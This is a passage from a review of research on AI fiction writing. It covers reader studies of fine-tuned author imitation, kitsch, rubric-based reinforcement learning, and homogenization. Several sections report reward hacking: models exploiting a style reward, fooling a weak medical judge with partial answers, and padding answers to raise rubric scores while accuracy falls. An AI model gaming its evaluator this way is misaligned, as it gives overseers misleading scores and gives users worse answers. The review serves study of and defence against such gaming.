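For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained that author's copy to turn the summaries back into the passages. They kept the passage used in the test out of the training data. This is a direct way of learning from exemplars, since it used no written criteria and no contrast set of lesser writing.

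Readers then compared one human passage with one machine passage, without knowing who had written either. When judging style, they also saw the original. The expert readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

### A bigger lead in style than in quality

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, its odds of winning are $p/(1-p)$, and the human passage's odds are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

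$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything higher favours the machine. Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the machine's passage 74% of the time, or a little under three times as often as the human one. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine, with the odds ratio in brackets:

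| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer in style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Experts, better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Readers judged the model's writing to be better after it was trained on celebrated books. Experts, who had clearly preferred the human passages, came to prefer the model's, and general readers liked the model's even more than before. But the trained model's lead over the human writers was much larger in style than in quality, especially among experts.

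It is tempting to conclude that the model mostly learned to imitate. That seems right for general readers. Comparing GPT-4o only with itself, fine-tuning raised its share of their choices from 53% to 80% on style, but only from 62% to 70% on quality. Among experts, though, its share rose from 32% to 74% on style and from 19% to 58% on quality, about 40 points each. The experts' quality score ended up lower mainly because it started lower. (The prompted figures cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, so these gains are approximate.)

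For some authors, readers' judgements of style and quality differed widely. With both groups of readers combined, the machine's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of the comparisons on style but 49% on quality. Its imitation of Tony Tulathimutte won 18% on style but 56% on quality. Across the 30 authors, the two win rates correlate at about 0.43.

The researchers also correlated readers' style judgements with their quality judgements. For experts, the correlation was 0.64 with prompted passages and 0.39 with fine-tuned ones, while for general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. If these correlations compare judgements of the same pairs, an evaluator that measured only closeness to the author's style would match the experts' quality judgements about 85% of the time on prompted passages and 71% on fine-tuned ones. Many of the reward models described earlier have accuracies in that range,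 so a score of 71% against expert preferences wouldn't show that an evaluator had learned anything beyond imitation.

### Fewer clichés or better models

Fine-tuning both brought the prose closer to a celebrated author's and removed habits typical of machine writing. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those it flagged, whereas this made little difference to general readers' choices.

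Clichés explain part of the link between detector scores and expert preferences. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude list the clichés in each passage, kept those that two of the researchers agreed on, and calculated the share of words they took up. This share accounted for 16% of the link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Most of the link therefore came from something else, though a count of clichés would miss many machine habits, such as explaining what a scene has just shown.

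So the experts may have rewarded the lack of machine-typical prose more than anything the model learned from great authors. Fine-tuning the same model on competent novels that nobody celebrates would test this. If experts liked the results just as much, the authors' acclaim would have had little to do with the improvement. Across all 30 authors, larger collections of training text did not go with better results, even though Tulathimutte's model learned from two books and Haruki Murakami's from more than 20.

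### Limits of the comparison

The task was imitation, which probably put the human writers at a disadvantage. They may not be good mimics, and they worked from 20 sample passages, while the fine-tuned models learned from hundreds of times as much text. Trained writers imitating Han Kang did worse than a model trained on her books, but the same writers might have won with stories of their own.

The summaries also supplied some of the hardest parts of the writing, because each came from a published passage in which a celebrated author had already decided what would happen and in what order. At 450 words, there was little room for late events to grow out of earlier ones, which was the first criterion in the ten-story rubric. Readers were judging sentences and voice far more than storytelling. When rating quality, they were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with no mention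 of originality.

GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned models' passages, and the researchers generated a new passage when one left out part of the summary or copied from the original. They describe no similar clean-up of the human passages. The models copied little from the imitated authors' other books. Phrases that also appear in those books made up at most 10% of a passage, and some of those words were already in the summary.

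The experts' preference on quality is less secure than the number of judgements suggests, and much less secure than the 74% result on style. They preferred the machine's passage in 156 of 270 choices, but those choices involved only 30 machine passages, each paired with three human ones. Their kappa of 0.67 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement) implies that all three experts agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs. They usually saw a clear winner, but it was the machine's passage only somewhat more often than the human one. The published range for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.02, allows for differences between readers but not for the small number of passages, so another 30 might have produced a tie.

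Nobody tested what the fine-tuned models write when they aren't imitating anyone. A model trained on Ishiguro might have learned some general skill that it could use in a new kind of story, or it might only be able to imitate him. Readers also never compared the imitations with the originals, because they could have recognized the originals or looked them up. The results therefore can't show how close the models came to the celebrated authors in quality.

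### What the writers said

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons readers gave for their choices. This companion paper uses the same 28 experts but only 131 general readers. It finds no significant gap between the two groups after fine-tuning, although there was one in the larger sample.

General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so readers can judge an imitation to be worse writing because it is faithful. Experts wrote more about narrative voice and specific images, and disliked passages that explained too much. All three experts who judged the Tulathimutte pair preferred the machine-written passage, one for its "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice". A general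 reader found it hard to follow and chose the human-written passage.

The idiosyncrasy the expert admired may have been Tulathimutte's. A model can apparently gain credit for originality by imitating an original writer, at least when the reader isn't asked to compare the passage with that writer's books.

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which passages a machine had written. Many were distressed. One was "pretty horrified", and another had begun asking, "What is something that can't be mimicked?" Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over more unusual passages. Several decided that the value of writing lies in the process and the experience behind it. That view is reasonable, but it makes quality impossible to judge from the text alone.

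The writers were reacting to a one-sided sample. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of passages: ten in which a reader had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred a machine's passage to a colleague's. They saw none of the many pairs in which the reader had preferred the human passage. Their distress was real, but they couldn't tell from these pairs how often readers preferred the machine's writing.

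Some of the writers also doubted their own training. One said that students arrive at writing programmes having read the same canon, and another said that "the homogenizing voice of AI is not different from the homogenizing impulse" of the programmes. If they are right, the experts' judgements partly reflect a shared education, and their preference for an imitation of a prizewinner is weaker evidence of quality than a similar preference among readers with different backgrounds.

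### Enjoying kitsch

A single reader can also give different answers to different questions about quality. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In one original, a drunk father screams his daughter's name in a playground, not knowing where she is. In GPT-4o's version, a grieving father clutches a stuffed lion and resolves to honour his daughter's memory by changing.

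The researchers borrow their idea of kitsch mainly from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. On this account, kitsch depicts things that reliably trigger stock emotions, presents them in a competent and conventional way, and adds nothing to how people already feel about them. In a pilot with 60 readers, votes on which story was kitschier split almost evenly, because people meant different things by the word. The main experiment therefore had 101 readers choose one of four definitions before they compared the stories. They also said which story they enjoyed more:

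| Chosen meaning of "kitsch" | Readers | Found the machine's story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, if they found the human one kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, if they found it kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85% | 50% | 64% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 71% | 52% | 80% |
| Bad art | 22 | 32% | 91% | 29% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42% | 64% | 72% |

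(The last two columns are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between readers and between stories.)

Readers found the machine's story kitschier 59.5% of the time and enjoyed it more 67% of the time. The first figure means little, because it combines answers from readers with opposite ideas of kitsch. Only about half the readers chose one of the two definitions closest to Kulka's. They usually picked the machine's story as kitschier, and were more likely to enjoy it when they did. Readers who took kitsch to mean bad art usually applied the word to the human story, even though it had won a prize.

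Klinge and colleagues warn against using enjoyment as the only measure of artistic value. The warning seems right, since a reader can enjoy a sentimental story and still recognize it as sentimental. But their results don't show that the prizewinners were better, because they never asked readers which story was better art, and the jury's choice is also an opinion.

They also argue that kitsch is almost inevitable given how developers train language models, because learning to predict text favours conventional phrasing and training on people's preferences favours whatever pleases most readers. The fine-tuned imitations count against part of this argument, because experts often liked them and clichés no longer revealed that a model had written them. But Kulka also thinks that kitsch borrows styles that other artists invented. By that standard, even a flawless imitation of Han Kang might be kitsch,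 and no blind reader could tell, because the fault would be in the style's origin.

### Different weights for different readers

Experts and general readers disagreed about writing by prompted AI in the imitation study, and earlier experiments had conflicted in the same way. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain the conflict with data from five of those experiments, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, emotional range and how predictable the text was to a language model. They treated each reader as having a private rubric with its own weights on these features. To estimate it, they trained a program more flexible than a set of weights on each reader's choices and recorded which features it relied on most.

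A program with no information about the readers' backgrounds sorted them into two groups. Most general readers were in one group, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, where variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. Literature students were split between the two. Predictability mattered about equally in both groups, but this kind of measurement doesn't show whether readers want more or less of a feature.

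Part of the difference may come from the texts each group read. Business students compared film synopses by a small model with synopses by average writers, and chose the AI's text 58% of the time. Literary experts chose the AI's story only 2% of the time, but the human stories they read came from the *New Yorker*. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. The imitation study is better evidence that expertise matters, because both groups judged the same pairs and reached opposite conclusions about the prompted passages.

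### Quality when readers disagree

Averaging the votes doesn't settle a disagreement like this, because the result depends on who votes. Experts chose the prompted GPT-4o passages as better written 19% of the time, and general readers chose them 62% of the time. GPT-4o would win the pooled vote if experts cast fewer than 28% of the votes, and they cast 12.5% in the author-by-author results of Chakrabarty and colleagues. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn mostly what general readers like, and an LLM judge with a typicality bias might well favor the same passages.

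General readers also disagreed with one another (kappas between 0.08 and 0.26), so the 70% who chose the fine-tuned passages on quality were often different people from one pair to the next. Such an average can help a publisher predict what a randomly chosen reader will prefer, but it is weak evidence of which passage has qualities that a careful reader would come to appreciate. Hume would have trusted the experts, who are more practised and agree more often, but their shared education makes that agreement less convincing.

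Quality in these experiments can therefore mean what most people enjoy, what trained readers admire, or what readers still value after thinking about why they liked it. A rubric fitted to one of these may do badly on the others. A claim that one text is better is most convincing when readers with different tastes agree. The fine-tuned passages come closest to that standard because both groups preferred them on quality, but the experts did so by a small margin and only for short imitations.

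## Training runs that optimise a learned rubric

### Rewarding an author's style

The models fine-tuned to imitate award-winning authors learned by predicting those authors' sentences, and readers judged the results only afterwards. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model mainly for writing like Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. Because this reward is explicitly for imitation, their results hint at what would happen if a learned rubric measured little besides style conformity.

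Their style judge is a program that scores how much two passages sound like the same writer. It learned from 978 books by 489 authors in Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Two passages from different books by one author counted as a full match, and two by different authors as no match. Both books in a pair had the same subject, so the program couldn't identify matches by subject alone.

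The style judge supplied 60% of the reward. Another 30% was a language model's rating of the content, and 10% was for completeness, which meant reaching about 1,500 words and ending on a finished sentence. The training method, group relative policy optimization, resembles the one Motwani and colleagues used.

On plots kept out of training, the style scores, from 0 to 1, were:

| Author | Trained model | GPT-oss-120B, the best untrained model |
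|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Twain | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Hardy | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Dickens | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The trained model has 8 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-oss-120B. But the same program produced both the training reward and these scores, and no people rated the stories. A high score could mean that the model writes like Austen, or that it has learned to produce text that the program wrongly scores as similar to Austen's.

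The effect on story quality is less clear, because the paper reports only style scores for these four authors. An earlier version, which covered Twain alone, gives all three scores for ten stories by each of six models. The trained model had the highest style score, 0.63 to GPT-4o's 0.51, but it scored 0.74 on completeness to GPT-4o's 0.87. A full-length story that breaks off mid-sentence gets 0.5, so 0.74 is about what the model would score if half of its stories ended that way.

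Liu and colleagues still concluded in that version that style can improve "without compromising narrative structure". The completeness scores don't support this, although without scores from before the style training, we can't tell whether that training caused the problem. The content scores don't support it either, because the small model that gave them could use only whole numbers from 1 to 4, and it gave a 3 to every story from five of the six models.

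The training runs showed signs of reward hacking. A smaller $\beta$ in the earlier formula for the ideal trained model, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raised the reward but made training less stable. When $\beta$ was too small, the model began to exploit the reward and its writing became erratic.

### A rubric and a human story

Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to write better stories rather than to imitate one author's style. Gemini 3 Flash scored the model's stories using their fiction rubric. They created the writing prompts by working backwards from their 1,388 anthologized stories.

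Six positive dimensions are worth up to 100 points in total: following the prompt, narrative arc, character, voice, scenes and setting, and thematic depth. Ten negative dimensions can take away up to 151 points for faults such as incoherence, stock phrases, over-explanation and stilted dialogue. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for something the rubric doesn't list. With $P$ and $N$ for the positive and negative totals, and $B$ and $D$ for the unlisted merits and faults,

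$$\text{score} = P - N + B - D$$

Much of this matches the taste behind the four criteria from the ten anthologized stories. A story loses points for explaining what a scene has already shown, ending on a heavy-handed moral, or straining after ornate language. The judge is instructed to treat a choice that works in its context as craft rather than a fault, which should protect a good fable. But the judge must also give a low score for any positive quality that a story doesn't attempt. "Girl" has hardly any plot, so it could lose most of the 20 points for narrative arc and regain at most 8 for a merit outside the rubric.

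For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and the original human story joins them as a sixth. The judge scores all six. Small deductions for repetition and wrong length then turn each score into a reward. If the model's own stories have an average reward of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then a model story with reward $r_i$ and the human story with reward $r^*$ get these weights at training step $t$:

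$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad A^*_t = \alpha_t\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \alpha_t = 0.4\,\min\left(1, \frac{t}{15}\right)$$

A positive weight makes that story's wording more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha_t$ phases in the human story over the first 15 steps.

Suppose the model's stories have an average reward of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story has a reward of 0.70. A model story with a reward of 0.55 has a weight of 1, while the human story, once phased in, has a weight of $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. If the model's stories become more alike and their standard deviation falls to 0.02, the human story's weight rises to 4. The human story therefore continues to influence the model when the model's own stories no longer differ much and training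 would otherwise tend to stall.

So the model partly learns to reproduce the human story, but only if the judge scores it above the model's average. A human story that scored below that average would get a negative weight, and training would steer the model away from it. This would happen even to a brilliant story if the rubric underrated it badly enough.

### Purple prose

The team added a penalty of up to 20 points for overwrought language after training had begun to produce purple prose. Rewarding voice, sensory detail and thematic depth naturally leads to purple prose, because a writer can seem to have more of all three by filling every sentence with metaphors. The penalty applies even when each metaphor is good on its own, since too many can still exhaust a reader.

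The penalty only partly worked. On a separate rubric called EQ-Bench Longform, GPT-5.4 rated purple prose at 15.5 out of 20 in the original model's stories and 14.5 in the trained model's, where higher is worse. Forced metaphor fell from 17.4 to 16.3. Predictability and weak dialogue fell much further, from 8.9 to 4.5 and from 11.8 to 5.5. The original model's prose was already very ornate, so the penalty may have done little more than stop training from making it worse.

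### What the human stories added

To find out whether the human story mattered, Rajendhran and colleagues trained another copy of the model with the rubric alone, using six of its own stories in each group. They also trained a copy in the ordinary way, to predict the text of the human stories with no rubric at all. GPT-5.4 scored the results:

| Training | Fiction rubric, all lengths | Fiction rubric, 8,000 to 12,000 words requested | EQ-Bench Longform |
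|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Predicting the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| Rubric only | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| Rubric and human story | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |

The rubric alone produced 31.2 of the 33.6 points gained. The human story seems to have helped most when the prompt asked for far more than 4,000 words, the longest length used in training. But the researchers trained each version only once, so the remaining 2.4 points could be due to chance.

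Training the model to predict the human stories made it much worse, and it rambled for more than twice the requested length. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had done well with that kind of training, but it was a stronger model writing short passages in one author's style at a time. If the anthologies improved this model's fiction, they did so mostly through the rubric and the prompts, and hardly at all through direct imitation.

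### What readers thought

All the scores in that table come from an LLM judge using a rubric, so the researchers also paid two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing to rate 60 pieces blind, made up of three models' responses to the same 20 prompts. The readers preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% range of 55% to 80%. The trained model won 51.2% of the time against Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size, with a range of 41% to 61%.

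LLM judges rated the trained model more favourably than human readers did. On a set of 32 creative prompts, ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also supplied the training reward, imply that the trained model would beat the larger one about 70% of the time. Ratings by Claude Sonnet 5 imply about 61%. The comparison with human readers is loose, because only 24 of the pieces they read came from the same set of prompts. Still, the advantage shrinks as the evaluator becomes less like the training judge, as one would expect if the model had partly adapted to what that judge scores highly.

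The two readers often disagreed, with scores that differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. An LLM judge gave one ghost story 83 out of 100, while one reader gave it 4 out of 5 and the other gave it 1, calling it "Just bizarre". Both readers noticed the model's distinctive voice but complained of overloaded language and contradictory details.

This is good evidence that training improved the model, though some of the prompts were for things like a wedding speech, not a story. It doesn't show what the anthologies contributed, because the readers saw no stories from the version trained without them.

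The model might also have memorised the anthologies and be reciting them. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave it 500 of the training prompts, it never reproduced 50 consecutive tokens of the matching story. When they gave it a story's opening and the planning notes that had accompanied the story in training, it reproduced at least 50 tokens in about 17% of cases. In 6% to 7% of cases, it continued word for word for 2,048 tokens, or well over a thousand words.

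Training used each story only about once, so the model may have memorised some of the more famous ones before then. Testing the original model would have settled this, but the audit didn't include it. The trained model doesn't seem to copy published passages in response to ordinary prompts, but a search for exact matches can't detect imitation of style.

### Where the judges ranked published stories

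In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored its own stories above published ones, 72.4 to 68.7 on average, even though the researchers designed the rubric partly to tell human fiction from machine fiction. Claude Opus 4.6's stories averaged 61.8 and the trained model's 52.1. For prompts that asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the published stories led by 71.4 to 59.5.

The ranking also depended on the judge. In a comparison that used an older version of the rubric, without the penalty for overwrought language, three judges each scored 100 published stories and 100 by GPT-5.4:

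| Judge | Fiction rubric, published | Fiction rubric, GPT-5.4 | EQ-Bench Longform, published | EQ-Bench Longform, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 93.4 | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.7 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 70.2 |

On EQ-Bench, both Gemini models ranked the published stories first, while GPT-5.4 ranked its own first. That looks like self-preference, but self-preference can't explain why all three judges preferred GPT-5.4's stories on the fiction rubric. They did so even though each prompt described the published story it came from, which gave the published stories an advantage.

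GPT-5.4 may write better short fiction than many anthologized authors, or the rubric may reward qualities that it can produce on demand. It is impossible to tell which without readers' opinions of the same stories. The result does count against the simplest worry about learned rubrics, that the judge just gives high scores to whatever most resembles published fiction. The judge could still be rewarding typical literary features, because a machine's blend of them can score higher for resemblance than any single original.

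### Higher scores and worse answers in medicine

Readers of the fiction thought training had helped, which matched the rubric scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines the medical run, in which judges with the rubric and judges without it came to opposite conclusions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. In separate runs, a weak judge or a strong one decided which criteria each answer met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

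With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to fool it. Among the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge sometimes gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

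The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly well, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. The same panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

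This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims. The researchers describe the link only as a correlation, since they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

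No doctors or patients compared the answers. The 78.4% preference comes from three language models, which may be biased towards conciseness. But a loss of nearly a point in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

The reversal would probably be smaller for fiction. Medical rubrics list facts for each question, so a model can gain points by mentioning more of them. Fiction rubrics usually describe qualities of a whole story, so mentioning more things doesn't obviously help. The fiction rubric that Rajendhran and colleagues used also devotes 60% of its main points to penalties, and people preferred the model trained on it to the original. The general problem does seem to apply to fiction, because a model can gain points with purple prose in roughly the way it gains them with padding on a medical rubric. A rubric that lists only virtues, like the four criteria from the ten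 stories, would be more vulnerable to this than one with penalties.

The reversal would also be harder to notice in fiction. Medical judges without a rubric can at least check whether an answer is true, but if readers of stories disagreed with a rubric, its designers could always reply that the readers had ordinary taste.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a criterion most easily if that criterion earns the same reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore hide a random part of each rubric at each step. With the earlier notation for weights $w_j$ and verdicts $c_j$, the reward becomes

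$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ stays in for that step and 0 if it drops out. All the answers to one prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

They trained models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from this judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge's scores with and without dropout were:

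| Questions | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late in training, full rubric | Late in training, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Scientific | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but hardly raised the peak. Stopping at the right moment would have helped more, since the scientific model's peak score without dropout was ten points higher than its score late in training with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every answer.

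Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three such criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's scores further. This method could suit fiction rubrics, which tend to reward subtlety through several differently worded criteria.

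Randomly dropping criteria mainly helps against superficial ways of satisfying them. It can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks or correct a mistaken one. If the rubric mistakenly rewards unexplained endings, the model would still learn to write them over a whole run, even though some steps wouldn't reward them.

A stopping signal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that needs no panel has a similar limit, because it measures how well a model has learned the rubric, not how good the rubric is. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when it couldn't see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop.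 But with the strong medical judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of the run, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers to that run's when it judged without rubrics.

### Repairing and renewing the rubric

Developers can also fix the criteria before training. The two-way editing test in *Rubrics on Trial* removes criteria that don't improve an answer, and Zhang and colleagues produced rubrics that trained better models by comparing varied, excellent answers. Clearer wording seems to help too. The fiction rubric describes what each range of points means, and the three judges agreed more closely when using it (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when using EQ-Bench, which only names its dimensions (0.64). Closer agreement leaves less room for one judge's peculiarities to influence training, though it doesn't make the criteria right.

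Such repairs can only address faults that appear in existing texts. The researchers saw the need to penalise purple prose when they read what their trained models wrote. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* partly automates that work by comparing answers during training to find new criteria.

Adding a heavy penalty for one flaw can inflate the scores of bad stories that avoid it. The official EQ-Bench formula gives forced metaphor five times the weight of any other dimension. Under it, the model trained only to predict human stories scored 41.9, compared with 32.2 for the original model and 45.7 for the model trained with the rubric and human stories. Its stories were repetitive and barely coherent, but they contained few metaphors. With equal weights, it scored 26.0, far below both other models. Developers who penalise purple prose heavily enough may get a model that takes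 no stylistic risks.

Experts could instead reread the model's work at intervals and rewrite the whole rubric from their comments. Ye and Benton tested a similar method on short stories, with a language model in place of the experts. Rewriting the rubric lets the criteria change as the model's faults change, and experts can object to something that nobody had thought to list. But turning comments into criteria loses a lot of information. Even the refined rubrics that Yoshida and colleagues inferred from reviewers' comments predicted new comments only moderately well.

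Cost limits how often people can do this. Rajendhran and colleagues paid their two readers $650, or about $5 per piece for each reader, including practice pieces. Their model wrote about 6,400 stories during training. Having one person read them all at that rate would cost around $30,000, while the LLM judge cost about $60. Having one person read ten stories at each of ten points in training would cost only about $500 and would probably have caught the purple prose. It might not have caught a loss of variety, because ten stories can each seem fresh to a reader who doesn't know that the model has written hundreds more like them.

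## Whether writing with AI makes texts more alike, and why

Homogenization is a fall in the differences between works by different people or models. Readers can detect it only by comparing a set of texts, and it can happen even while every text improves.

Suppose four people each write a story alone. Readers score the stories 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and all four have different endings. The same people then write with an AI assistant. The new stories score 7, 7, 7 and 8, but three of them end with the narrator waking from a dream. The average score rises from 5.5 to 7.25. Someone who reads one story is probably better off, but the four stories now have only two different endings between them.

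To measure this, Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, give each text $d$ a score for its average similarity to the other $n-1$ texts on the same topic:

$$\text{hom}(d) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

They then average these scores over all the texts. If any pair of stories has a similarity of 1 for sharing an ending and 0 otherwise, the average for the four stories rises from 0 to 0.5.

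Real studies need finer measures of similarity. Rouge-L compares wording by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a program computes from each text. Texts with similar lists mostly have similar meanings, though the lists also reflect some style. Researchers can also compare structure, for instance by scoring how well each essay's paragraphs connect and checking how much the scores vary. These measures can disagree, since two essays might make the same three points in completely different words.

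### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help.

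Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for "usefulness", which meant suiting the audience and having the potential to become a publishable book. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test. The most creative writers' stories hardly improved.

Stories in the two AI groups were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with up to five, than without AI. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were 11% and 9% of that range. The AI-aided stories were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were.

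The toy experiments had not ruled out this combination of more novelty in each work and less variety overall. But people borrow features from almost any example, so this experiment doesn't show the convergence was specific to AI. Writers who all got their ideas from one human author might have converged just as much.

Padmakumar and He's experiment gives more evidence about causes because it compared two models. They had 38 freelance writers produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. This version of GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, while InstructGPT had also been trained on human feedback. Whenever a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue.

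| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that were unique | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The passages people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT added. Its five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's, with an average similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

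GPT-3 did shift every measure slightly in the same direction. It moved the average similarity of key points about a third as far as InstructGPT did, so a small effect may have gone undetected. Jo and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that each text's similarity score depends on all the other texts in its group, which makes ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Padmakumar and He used an ordinary test for the similarity scores. For unique key points they used a test that shuffles the groups, and InstructGPT's essays were significantly less varied on that measure too.

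### How much of the text the AI writes

The software in both of these experiments allowed only one way of using AI. Jo and Raghavan ran two experiments in which people could use it more or less as they liked. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants had access to GPT-5 mini and had to use it at least once.

Most people with access to AI asked it for a complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings, than the texts people finally submitted, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People removed much of this similarity by editing and asking for changes, but the final texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the final stories, the extra overlap in wording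 had almost disappeared, and the remaining similarity was in meaning and style.

Jo and Raghavan also had half the participants compete for a bonus for being the most original, while the other half could earn one by meeting a rubric for technical quality. Among people with AI, pitches written for the originality bonus were more varied than those written to the rubric, by six of seven embedding measures. Stories usually differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Without AI, the type of bonus made little difference to the variety of stories and had a weaker effect on pitches.

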